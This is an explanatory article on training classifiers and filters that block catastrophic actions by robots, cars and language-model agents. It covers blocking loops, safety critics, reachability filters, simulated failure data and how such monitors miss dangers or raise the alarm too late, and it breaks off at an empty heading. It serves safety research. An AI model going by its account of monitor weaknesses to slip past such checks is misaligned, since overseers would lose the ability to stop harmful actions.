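# Training catastrophe classifiers without real catastrophes

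## What a catastrophe classifier does and why its training data are missing

A catastrophe classifier is a learned model that scores a state or a proposed action for the danger of catastrophe, so that a control system can block dangerous actions before they take effect. A catastrophe is an outcome that the system's overseer will not accept even once. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is learning to drive. An overseer can tolerate the car driving slowly, which is only poor performance, but not hitting a pedestrian, even at the start of training. The same distinction applies to robots, game-playing programs and software agents that run on language models.

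Classifiers normally learn from examples of both classes, so a spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate email. Training a catastrophe classifier is difficult mostly because it needs examples of catastrophes, or substitutes for them, and people build it so that catastrophes never occur.

### The blocking loop

A wheeled robot carries supplies along a path beside a cliff. Its state at any moment is everything that affects what can happen next, including its position, speed and heading, and whether the rock under its wheels is wet. An action is a command the robot can carry out in that state, such as "half a metre forward" or "brake". The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states and actions.

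Suppose the robot stands 40 centimetres from the edge and its policy proposes moving half a metre forward. Before the command reaches the motors, the classifier takes in the state and the proposed action and returns a score, say 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the designers' threshold of 0.2, so the system blocks the command and sends "brake" instead. If the policy had proposed a turn away from the edge, the score might have been 0.01 and the command would have gone through. The system repeats this check at the next decision.

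The replacement can be a fixed command, as here, or the system can make the policy choose again until an action scores low enough. The system can also penalize the agent for the blocked attempt. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, show the mechanism on a small grid where reaching the goal earns +1 and stepping into a lava pit earns −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the overseer keeps it on its square and gives it a penalty at least as large as the pit's. The agent never enters the lava, but it becomes less likely to try again. This works because someone can list the lava squares. As Saunders and colleagues point out, such hand-written rules do not scale to settings with diverse accidents, which is the reason for learning a classifier.

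The classifier can pass a dangerous action as safe (a false negative), which destroys the robot, or flag a safe action as dangerous (a false positive), which delays it by perhaps a few seconds. Because a false negative is so much worse, the threshold for flagging an action should be low, but not so low that the robot brakes at every proposed action and never delivers anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn its task.

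Another, less obvious drawback of blocking is that nobody finds out what the blocked action would have done. If the classifier wrongly flags a safe shortcut, the robot never takes it, so the false positive can persist indefinitely, whereas a false negative eventually shows up in the records as a wreck. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, build this missing feedback into their mathematical model of cautious learning, where an agent that abstains observes nothing about the reward it would have received by acting.

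### Why trial and error cannot supply the failures

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting an agent act, giving it numerical rewards and shifting the policy towards the actions that led to high rewards. The agent makes many mistakes during training, which could supply examples of failure, but the catastrophes would have to happen first. A model-free agent has no internal model of how its surroundings work and adjusts its behaviour only from the rewards it has received. Saunders and colleagues argue that, without prior knowledge, such an agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the result. The cliff robot, for example, has no reason to rate "forward" lower at the edge than anywhere else until it has fallen.

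Attaching the penalty in advance would require someone to specify which states should be penalized, and on a real hillside that specification is the classifier the engineers lack. Learning from similar events is more promising. A robot that has dropped off a kerb might come to avoid cliffs, but only if its policy treats kerbs and cliffs as alike, which the reward doesn't guarantee.

An agent that learns from a catastrophe may not retain the lesson. In Atari experiments described in a later section, Saunders and colleagues found that even after an agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking the forbidden action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3. They attribute these continued attempts to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. An agent like this retains the lesson only if it keeps failing.

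Agents that have a model of their surroundings could do better. They could explore the safe regions, learn how things behave there and infer what would happen elsewhere, much as chemists avoid certain compounds to which no human has ever been exposed (a comparison from the same paper). But the inference is only as accurate as the model, which was also learned without any examples of cliffs.

### The base rate

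Waiting for accidents during normal operation does not help. Suppose the robot is already competent and causes one catastrophe per million decisions, and its engineers keep a log of 100,000 decisions. The expected number of catastrophes in the log is 0.1. The chance that it contains none at all is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

Nine in ten such logs would contain no positive examples, and a classifier that always returned "safe" would score perfectly on them. A log without positives is also weak evidence of safety, because a robot thirty times as dangerous would still produce one about 5% of the time. To collect 1,000 positives, which is a modest training set, the engineers would need about a billion decisions, 1,000 of which would send a robot off the cliff.

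Engineers can rebalance a training set to make positives less rare, then correct the scores for the distortion, but rebalancing cannot produce a positive from a log that has none. Adding more uneventful data also helps little. If each decision independently carries the same tiny chance of disaster, the relative error of the estimated disaster rate is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of disasters. Estimating the rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 disasters, almost regardless of how many safe decisions the data include. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on road-crash prediction, makes the argument with Fisher information, a measure of how much information a data set carries about an unknown quantity, and concludes that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient. A classifier's task is harder than estimating a single rate, because it has to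 learn how the danger varies from state to state.

Road traffic provides a real base rate to compare with the invented one. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the 2025 death rate at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, a test fleet would average about 0.01 deaths in a million miles and would need to drive about 91 billion miles to accumulate 1,000. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) adds that rarity causes problems in combination with the high dimensionality of driving, where road layout, weather, speeds and other drivers' behaviour all vary at once. A thousand crashes would cover only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Medical diagnosis and aerospace have the same problem.

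### What theory requires when errors are irreversible

A cleverer learning algorithm would not get round this problem. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, using a toy case they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the information it needs is not available until the choice is irrevocable. Every theorem in this area that guarantees a good result relies on an additional assumption. Some assume that all errors are recoverable, for instance because the environment resets the agent periodically. Others assume that the agent has a known safety constraint or safe policy, or that it can ask for help.

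In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider agents whose performance is certain to approach the best achievable in any computable environment. To earn that guarantee, an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1, any given event either happens eventually or becomes permanently inaccessible. This includes the agent's own destruction. The result assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives near-maximal reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. They propose having a mentor explore on the agent's behalf.

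*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyzes how much a mentor can help an agent avoid catastrophe. At each of $T$ successive steps, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action or queries the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ of action $y_t$ is the probability of getting through that step without catastrophe, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving the whole run. The agent never observes the payoffs, which is realistic because someone watching a robot can see whether it fell but not how likely it was to fall. Regret is the mentor's survival probability minus the agent's. The aim is for both the expected regret and the share of steps that need a query to approach zero as $T$ grows.

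Since the mentor cannot comment on every input, the agent needs some licence to carry advice from one situation to another. The authors call it local generalization. For some constant $L$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. In words, what the mentor would do at a nearby spot on the path is almost as safe here as what the mentor would do here, and the gap can grow no faster than the distance.

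Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor goes to zero, worst-case expected regret goes to 1, meaning that the mentor survives for certain and the agent almost certainly does not. The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections and makes one of two actions safe in each, independently of the neighbouring sections, so an agent can only guess in a section where it has not queried. For example, with $T$ at a million, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But an agent that has queried in only a tenth of the sections will guess wrong on about 45% of its steps, and its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

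The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn when there is no risk of catastrophe. The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or it must have finite VC dimension and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily on a few points. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of behaviour a class can produce. The algorithm keeps a weight on each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and usually acts on a policy drawn according to the weights. It queries the mentor when the current input is too far from every earlier queried input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes and the distance check limits the harm from each one, so regret and the query rate both go to zero.

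The cliff robot can learn to stay on the path without anyone recording a fall, because it relies on the mentor's answers and the assumption about similar states instead of examples of catastrophes. However, it may need many queries. The bound on queries grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions of the input. Leaving constants and logarithms aside, the bound for a million decisions is about 100,000 queries in one dimension and about 720,000 in ten. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so it is worthless if the mentor is reckless. In the sequel, which extends the approach to agents that must also earn high reward, Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They also concede that it relies on measuring the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something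 that does not exist.

Liaw and Plaut drop the mentor but keep the similarity assumption, and they add a safe "do nothing" action and a baseline policy that works in familiar conditions. Their agent learns well if its inputs stay within a limited distance of familiar ones. They prove that if every input is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can learn when acting would be beneficial, and the best option is to abstain every time.

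### Substitute failure data and three questions to ask of it

In practice, the outside information is mostly substitute failure data, training examples that stand in for real catastrophes. Engineers can repeatedly drive a simulated robot off a simulated cliff, or train a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and use it to generate falls. They can search operating records for near misses and precursors, such as a robot skidding to a stop ten centimetres from the edge. They can show people hypothetical states and ask which ones look dangerous. They can also record a competent driver's demonstrations and treat departures from them as suspicious. For language-model agents, they can write or generate records of an agent doing something unacceptable, such as deleting a company's files.

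Whichever of these a team uses, it should check that the labels are right. A simulator labels states according to its own physics, so if its rock is never slippery, it will label a speed as safe even if the real robot could not stop from it. A person judging from a picture can make the same mistake. Labelling a dangerous state "safe" does more harm than leaving it out, because it trains the classifier towards a false negative.

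The training data need to cover the relevant kinds of failure. Ten thousand examples of a robot driving forward over an edge, even if all are labeled correctly, don't teach a classifier to flag an edge that crumbles under a parked robot. The number of examples is a poor measure of coverage, since a generator that can easily produce one kind of accident will produce many of that kind.

Finally, the examples may not resemble real ones. If every simulated cliff has the same grey texture, the classifier may learn to respond to the texture, and its scores on sandstone cliffs will then be unreliable. This is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a classifier was trained on and those it is used on. High accuracy on simulated falls that the engineers held back from training does not rule it out, because those cliffs are grey too.

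## Deciding which states to label as dangerous

A recording of a crash may contain hundreds of states, most of which show nothing wrong. Before collecting substitute failure data, a team has to decide which parts of a failed trajectory to label "dangerous". It could label only the failure itself, such as the frames in which the robot has already gone over the cliff. Other options are the last few seconds before the failure, every state from which no action could still have prevented it, and the action that made it likely. This choice determines how early the classifier can warn of a failure.

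### Why the final second is too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake but not swerve. Its driver takes one second to react, and the brakes then slow it by 6 m/s every second. The car covers 15 m before the brakes act and another $15^2 / (2 \times 6) = 18.75$ m while braking, so it needs 33.75 m to stop. The collision therefore becomes unavoidable once the obstacle is less than 33.75 m away, which is 2.25 seconds before the car would reach it at constant speed. This is the point of no return, after which no available action can prevent the failure.

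If the engineers label only the final second of each recorded crash, the classifier learns to raise the alarm 15 m from the obstacle. The car covers those 15 m while the driver reacts and hits the obstacle at full speed. Even a system that braked instantly would hit it at 6.7 m/s. Testing the classifier on other crash recordings would not expose the fault if the engineers had labelled those the same way.

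A longer window helps, but no single length suits every case. With a reaction time of one second, the point of no return comes $1 + v/(2b)$ seconds before the crash, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the deceleration. That is 3.5 seconds at 30 m/s, the same at 15 m/s on a wet road that halves the deceleration, and 1.4 seconds at 5 m/s. A fixed window of 2.25 seconds would label the fast car "safe" for more than a second after its crash had become certain. It would also label the slow car "dangerous" when it could still stop easily, but that error is less serious. A team that has to guess should choose a long window, and it can leave doubtful states out of the training set instead of labeling them safe.

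Even with the point of no return labelled exactly, a classifier that flags only doomed states is useless if the system applies it to the present state, because nothing can help once the classifier flags it. The system has to apply the classifier to the state that the proposed action would lead to, or score the action directly. For example, when a car is 34 m from the obstacle, the dangerous action is to carry on for another tenth of a second.

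### Catastrophes with a distant cause

People can label dangerous actions directly if the right moment to intervene is obvious. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe "locally avoidable" if the agent can avert it by changing course just before it happens. In their version of Pong, a catastrophe occurs when the agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen. Moving the paddle up at the last moment prevents this, so the person blocking the agent's actions needed no skill at the game. A classifier trained on 120 labelled catastrophes blocked all the rest.

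Losing a point in Pong is a different kind of failure. The agent often can't prevent it at the last moment, because the critical error came hundreds of frames earlier. A labeler would find no action worth blocking in the last few frames, and would need to understand the game well to identify the earlier mistake. Saunders and colleagues used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so we can't infer from the figure of 120 how many labels the other kind would take. They note that driving has both kinds. A driver can usually avoid a parked car at the last moment, but if a lorry driver starts down a long hill too fast, the brakes may fail several minutes later.

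### Intrinsic fear: labelling a fixed number of steps

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) tested an early method of labelling states automatically, using agents that were learning to play games. Whenever an agent suffered a catastrophe, the program stored a fixed number of preceding states, $k$, as dangerous and the earlier states of that episode as safe. It trained a neural network, the fear model, on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states to estimate the probability that a state would lead to catastrophe within $k$ steps. The program kept the dangerous states, so the fear model continued to train on them long after the agent had stopped making the mistakes that led to catastrophe.

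Unlike the blocking loop, this method let the agent carry out every action. It subtracted a multiple of the fear score from the value the agent was learning to assign to its actions, so the agent gradually learned to avoid danger states.

The best value of $k$ depended on the game. In Adventure Seeker, a toy game in which the player earns more for standing higher on a hill but falls off if she goes too far, five steps was enough, and all the agents stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the researchers also started with five steps. Some agents then survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave non-zero scores to exactly the five steps before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers widened the window to 20.

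They also tried three Atari games with a window of five steps, counting each lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agents with intrinsic fear scored higher and died less often than ordinary ones. In Freeway, they learned to score, which the ordinary agents never did in the time allowed. In Seaquest, they scored higher but died about as often. The authors suspect that the agent was accepting deaths in exchange for points, which is possible under a penalty but not when dangerous actions are blocked.

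Lipton and colleagues' agents produced failures by dying, so the researchers did not have to collect any beforehand. Each death supplied only 5 or 20 danger states. These deaths are acceptable in a game, but on a real system the method would need substitute failures.

### Carrying the label back with a safety critic

A safety critic does not need a fixed window. It is a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the probability of future failure after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. The action leads to some next state $s'$. If $s'$ is a failure, the probability of failing is 1. If it isn't, the system may still fail later, and the probability of that is the critic's own value for $s'$ and the next action $a'$. Averaging over the possible next states and actions gives

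$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[c(s') + (1 - c(s'))\,\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big].$$

The discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later failures count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing.

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) use this equation in *Learning to be Safe*, but check the current state for failure instead of the next one. They point out that an ordinary classifier could learn a label for a single time step, but that estimating total future risk requires reasoning about later steps too. Training moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation, which includes its estimate for the following step. The failure label therefore spreads back through the data one step at a time.

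### Carrying the label back with reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, asks whether the system can still escape. It starts from a margin $l(s)$, which is positive in states that have not failed and negative in states that have. For a car, the margin could be the distance to the obstacle. The reachability value $V(s)$ is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as well as possible from $s$ onwards. That is either the present margin or the lowest later one, whichever is smaller, and the best action is the one that keeps the later one highest:

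$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}.$$

If $V(s)$ is negative, the system will fail whatever it does. Its sign therefore changes at the point of no return.

A chain of four states shows how the two equations differ. In state 1 a car is far from an obstacle, in state 2 it is close, in state 3 it is too close to stop, and in state 4 it has crashed. "Go" moves the car to the next state. "Brake" holds it in place in states 1 and 2, but in state 3 both actions lead to the crash. The margins are 3, 2, 1 and −1.

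The reachability value of state 4 is −1. The value of state 3 is the smaller of 1 and −1, which is −1, although the car has not hit anything yet. In state 2 the car can brake and keep its margin of 2, so the value is 2. By the same reasoning, the value of state 1 is 3.

The critic's values also depend on what the driver does next. The table gives these values for a careful driver who always brakes and a reckless one who always goes, with $\gamma = 0.7$. Going in state 2 leads to state 3, where a crash is certain at the next step, so going scores $0.7 \times 1 = 0.7$. Braking in state 2 scores 0 for the careful driver, but $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ for the reckless driver, because he goes at the following step.

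| State | Margin $l$ | Reachability value $V$ | Critic, careful driver (go / brake) | Critic, reckless driver (go / brake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, far | 3 | 3 | 0 / 0 | 0.49 / 0.34 |
| 2, close | 2 | 2 | 0.70 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.49 |
| 3, too close | 1 | −1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 4, crashed | −1 | −1 | n/a | n/a |

With a threshold of 0.4, the careful driver's critic flags exactly the right actions. The reckless driver's critic also flags braking in state 2, even though braking there would save him. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the same problem in real training data. If the data include trajectories from a random policy at the start of training, even a cautious action can look unsafe because risky ones follow it. They therefore train the critic on trajectories in which it has already filtered out the actions it considers too risky.

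Reachability avoids this pessimism by assuming the best possible actions, which can make it too optimistic. If the emergency controller is worse than the best one, it may crash from a state with a positive value.

The critic's discount can also make its score very low when a crash is certain but still many steps away. Srinivasan and colleagues use the discount to limit how far back the failure signal travels, and *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) gives their setting as 0.7. Suppose the car from the braking example makes ten decisions a second and has just passed its point of no return. If it carries on at constant speed, it will crash at the 23rd step, and the critic's score is $0.7^{22}$, or about 0.0004. Raising the discount, $\gamma$, to 0.97 raises the score to 0.51. The threshold and the discount therefore have to suit each other and the length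 of warning needed. *Safe Autonomous Racing* reports that, on a simple simulated system, the critic largely identified the correct safe states, but only with a well-chosen threshold.

### What safety critics need

Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable and then use it to restrict the agent on a harder task. In one simulated test, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then learned to move at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often.

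Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) collected failures on purpose in *Recovery RL*. In one task, a simulated arm had to lift a block out of a group without toppling any. To make toppling likely, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close. They gave the critic 20,000 transitions, each a single step from one state to the next. It still worked well with 1,000, but performance dropped significantly with fewer. The number of failures was smaller than the number of transitions, since not every transition contains a failure.

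When their system did fail, the critic had usually raised the alarm and a separate recovery policy had taken control, but either the alarm came too late or the recovery policy was not good enough. The authors find this encouraging because the same alarm could summon a human supervisor. That would help only if the alarm came early enough for a person to act.

### Latent safety filters

Computing a reachability value requires knowing where each action leads, which is hard to write down for something like sweets sliding around in a bag. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a world model instead. The model works on camera images, each compressed into a set of numbers called the latent state.

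They train the world model on recorded images and actions, then train a small classifier to separate latent states that show a failure from those that don't. The classifier's output is the margin $l$. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then uses the world model to learn both $V$ and a fallback policy that keeps $V$ high. In use, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If $V$ at that state is above a small positive threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

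The person labelling the images only has to recognize failures that have already happened. A block that is toppling but has not landed gets the label "safe". This label is correct here because the equation for $V$ carries the danger back to earlier states, but it would be a dangerous mistake in a stand-alone classifier.

The authors solve a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\,l(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}.$$

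The discount guarantees that the equation has only one solution. Without it, a value of −1 for state 2 of the chain would also satisfy the equation, because braking there leads back to state 2 and the equation only compares the state's value with itself. But discounting can also make a state look safe when a crash is unavoidable. If the margin is 1 before a crash and −1 at the crash, a state $k$ steps from an unavoidable crash has the value $1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this value becomes positive at seven steps, so the filter would treat the state as safe. With the paper's $\gamma = 0.9999$, that doesn't happen until about 6,900 steps.

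The first test of the filter used a simulated car avoiding a round obstacle, for which the exact answer could be computed. The training data were 2,000 trajectories of random driving, which the simulator labelled automatically. The learned value wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. When a world model was then trained on data without right turns, the filter flagged states from which the car could escape only by turning right, so its point of no return depended on which actions the data contained.

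In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The training data combined the arm's own attempts with 200 demonstrations by a human operator, some safe and some unsafe. In one failed trajectory, the reachability value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier responded only at step 28, when they had fallen.

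Over 50 trials, the arm knocked over a red block in 36% without the latent safety filter and 20% with it. With a safety critic trained using the same world model and failure classifier, the arm knocked over a block in 28% of trials at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 cut this to 22%, but the arm then left the task unfinished in 70% of trials, compared with none for the filter. The difference between 20% and 22% is a single trial, so the filter's main advantage over the stricter critic was that the arm still finished the task.

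The last test used a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. The lead author labelled them all in about two and a half hours by marking the frame where each failure began. A policy trained on unsafe lifts spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out.

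Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, needed similar data for two other tasks. They used 1,286 failed and 1,714 safe trajectories for a simulated arm that had to avoid toppling a vase, and 150 failed and 350 successful ones for a real arm throwing a tomato into a bin. They also found that an error in the world model could delay the filter's intervention until the vase had tilted too far to recover.

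Reachability thus makes labelling easier, but it still requires examples of failure. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the world model needs some unsafe data, because the filter can guard only against outcomes the model can predict. Spilling a bag of sweets 150 times does little harm, but for most catastrophes the examples would have to be substitutes for the real event.

### Which labels the substitute data can support

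Engineers can use simulated crashes to assign any of these labels. They can save the simulator's state at each moment before a crash, restart from there with different actions, and find the last moment at which one of those actions still prevents the crash. They can do the same search in a world model if its training data included similar failures.

Near misses contain no failure, but they help locate the point of no return because they include states where failure was still avoidable. For example, a car that stopped just short of an obstacle was still able to stop in time one second earlier. Measures such as time to collision, the time left before impact at the present speed, can rank near misses by how close they came to failure. Safe demonstrations are less informative about danger. They show that the person or controller in charge could manage a state, so they supply only examples of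 "safe".

People looking at hypothetical states can label visible failures, and they can often pick out the dangerous action if the catastrophe is locally avoidable. The point of no return is harder to judge from a picture. A car 30 m from an obstacle can stop in about 7 m if it is moving at 5 m/s, but at 15 m/s it can no longer stop in time, and a photograph looks the same in both cases. The labeller needs to see the speed or a short video.

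For language-model agents, the action is usually the easiest thing to label, because a record lists the agent's commands one by one and whoever writes a synthetic failure knows which command does the damage. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the label belongs on the command that sends the email, even if the record shows no sign of trouble until a complaint twenty steps later.

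## Producing crashes in a simulator

A simulator is a program that computes what happens to a robot or vehicle after each action. In a hand-built simulator, unlike a world model, people write the physical rules and model the objects. A simulated crash takes only computing time, so engineers can produce as many as they like, but it is hard to make them resemble crashes the real system could have.

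### From a list of failures to a trained classifier

Suppose the engineers of the cliff robot want to train its classifier entirely in simulation. They first choose which types of failure to simulate, such as driving over the edge, sliding over it on wet rock, and standing on an edge that crumbles. This choice determines what they have to build, because a simulator in which all rock is solid will never produce a crumbling edge.

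They then generate failures of each type and matching successes. If every simulated fall happens in rain and every safe run in sunshine, the classifier can score perfectly by detecting rain. A matched success has the same path, weather and speed as the fall and differs only in what the robot did. The engineers can save the simulator's state when the robot is 40 centimetres from the edge, run it once with "forward" and once with "brake", and label each run by whether the robot fell, so nobody has to judge how dangerous the state looks.

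The engineers should also vary whatever the simulator is likely to get wrong, a practice called domain randomization. They can change the lighting, the camera angle and the colour of the rock from run to run. None of these will then predict a fall, so the classifier has to rely on something else, such as the distance to the edge.

Researchers can also vary the simulator's physics, including the friction, the robot's weight and the delay before its brakes act. If the classifier can't observe the friction, the same visible state will only sometimes end in a fall. When 30% of the friction values lead to a fall, the most accurate score the classifier can give is 0.3, which is above the robot's threshold of 0.2. Varying the physics makes the classifier more likely to flag states whose outcome depends on something it can't observe. If the physics vary far too widely, it will flag almost everything.

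### Collision prediction for a real drone

Sadeghi and Levine (2016) ran an early test of this approach on real hardware in *CAD2RL*. They used only simulated images to train a neural network to fly a small drone through buildings with a single camera. They modelled 12 hallways, used nine for training, and randomized the wall textures, lighting and furniture. The network divides each camera image into a grid of 41 by 41 cells and scores how safe it is to fly towards each one.

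In the first stage of training, each direction's label recorded whether an obstacle lay within one metre. This is a crude measure of danger, because a drone can often turn away in time, and a clear metre may lead into a dead end. In the second stage, the program therefore placed the drone at random points, tried all 1,681 directions from each, and continued every flight for a few steps under the current policy. A direction scored higher the further the drone stayed from obstacles, and a collision ended the flight. Nobody could collect these labels with a real drone, because it would have to return to the same point 1,681 times.

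Sadeghi and Levine then flew a real drone through two university buildings. It collided 10 times in about 219 metres. With the first-stage network, it collided 20 times over almost the same distance, so labelling by simulated outcome halved the collisions. One collision every 22 metres is tolerable for a light drone in a corridor, but it would be a very high rate for real catastrophes.

They also tested whether the random textures mattered by comparing how well different networks recognized free space in 620 real images with measured depths. The network trained on randomized hallways beat those trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also beat a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of one of the two buildings in the test images. However, this second comparison was between nine artificial hallways and one realistic one, so it doesn't show how well training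 on nine realistic hallways would have worked.

### Letting an untrained agent fail

The easiest way to produce failures is to let an agent act before it has learned its task. A random policy would soon drive the simulated robot off the cliff, but it would rarely reach high speed or the far end of the path, so its falls would cover only some of the dangerous states. Researchers therefore usually keep collecting data as the agent improves.

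Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, begin with one trial of a random controller and then let the agent plan its own actions. Each training episode changes something that the agent cannot observe, such as the width of the car it is driving. From these episodes they train an ensemble, a group of networks that each predict the next state and whether it is catastrophic. On the target task, the agent chooses the plan $A$ with the highest value of

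$$R(A) - \lambda\, g(A),$$

where $R(A)$ is the predicted reward and $\lambda$ sets the degree of caution. To compute $g(A)$, the program takes the share of networks that predict a catastrophe at each step, counting only predictions above a set probability, and adds up these shares over the plan. For example, if two of five networks predict that the car will touch the edge of the road at the third step, and three predict it at the fourth, then $g(A) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1$. With $\lambda = 50$, the agent will prefer a plan that all five networks consider safe unless the risky one earns at least 50 more.

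In one test, the agents trained on simulated cars between 0.05 and 0.10 units wide and then had to take a tight corner in a car 0.20 wide. Agents without the catastrophe penalty hit the edge of the road on nearly every attempt. The cautious agent hit it much less often and was the only one to complete the turn. Caution helped less in a pole-balancing task, where the agents trained on poles between 0.4 and 0.8 long. Once the pole was 1.5 or longer, nearly every method failed on every attempt, and the cautious agent only delayed the failure.

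Srinivasan and colleagues also pretrain their safety critic where failures do no harm. The agent picks actions that the critic scores just below the threshold, because these are the most informative about where danger begins. The researchers also set the threshold and the discount at this stage, since adjusting them on the target task would cause the failures they want to avoid. In a simulated task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent fell only 1% of the time while learning. It took the long way round with a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge with a threshold of 0.2.

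Their proof that the agent stays safe on the target task assumes that the pretraining data cover every state and action the agent will meet there. They could change the task moderately, for instance by increasing the friction under a walking robot's feet. The assumption would be much less likely to hold in a move from simulation to a real machine, which neither they nor Zhang and colleagues attempted.

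### Perturbing successful runs

Engineers can produce failures by altering successful runs. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train a failure detector for robot arms. It starts with scripted successes on 52 tasks in the RLBench simulator, divides each run into steps and alters one step at random. The gripper can fail to close, close beside the object, pick up the wrong object, or put the right one in the wrong place. Each altered run is paired with the original as its matched success.

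They also used BridgeDataV2, a collection of recordings of real robots. A recording can't be rerun with a different action, so they kept the images and changed the instruction. For example, images of a robot putting a spoon in a bowl show a failure if the instruction is to put the spoon beside the bowl. In other cases, they replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing.

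The team also produced faulty plans. They started with correct plans and either had a language model change one object or destination, or used a simple rule to delete a step, change the order or insert a contradictory step. The data set has more than 36,000 examples, balanced between successes and failures. To check that the failures were realistic, the researchers ran an existing robot policy on 92 simulated tasks and classified three of its failures on each by hand. The mix of failure types was similar to the mix in their data set.

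They used the data to fine-tune a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, and tested it on three sets of real-world examples it had not seen. The table gives the share of examples it judged correctly after different kinds of training.

| Failure data used in training | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated only | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
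| Real recordings only | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on simulated failures alone raised accuracy on simulated tests from 0.65 to 0.82, but it hardly helped on real images and made the RoboVQA result worse. Adding the real recordings gave the best result on all three sets. Part of that gain may come from the larger number of examples, since accuracy also rose steadily with the amount of data.

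The team then used the detector to monitor a real arm, which could retry a failed step up to three times. Over three tasks, the arm succeeded in 44 of 60 runs, compared with 34 without a detector. When a person moved or swapped objects during the run, the detector raised successes from 9 to 38 out of 60. Without failure training, the same vision-language model reduced successes in the undisturbed runs from 34 to 28, because it was poor at telling success from failure.

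Guardian checks a physical step by comparing images from before and after it, so it can't block the step. That is acceptable if the failure is a cup left in the wrong place, because the robot can pick it up again. Guardian's check on plans is closer to a catastrophe classifier because it runs before the arm moves. Altering one step also produces mostly failures that are a single mistake away from success, and would miss failures that build up from many small errors.

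### Searching for dangerous traffic

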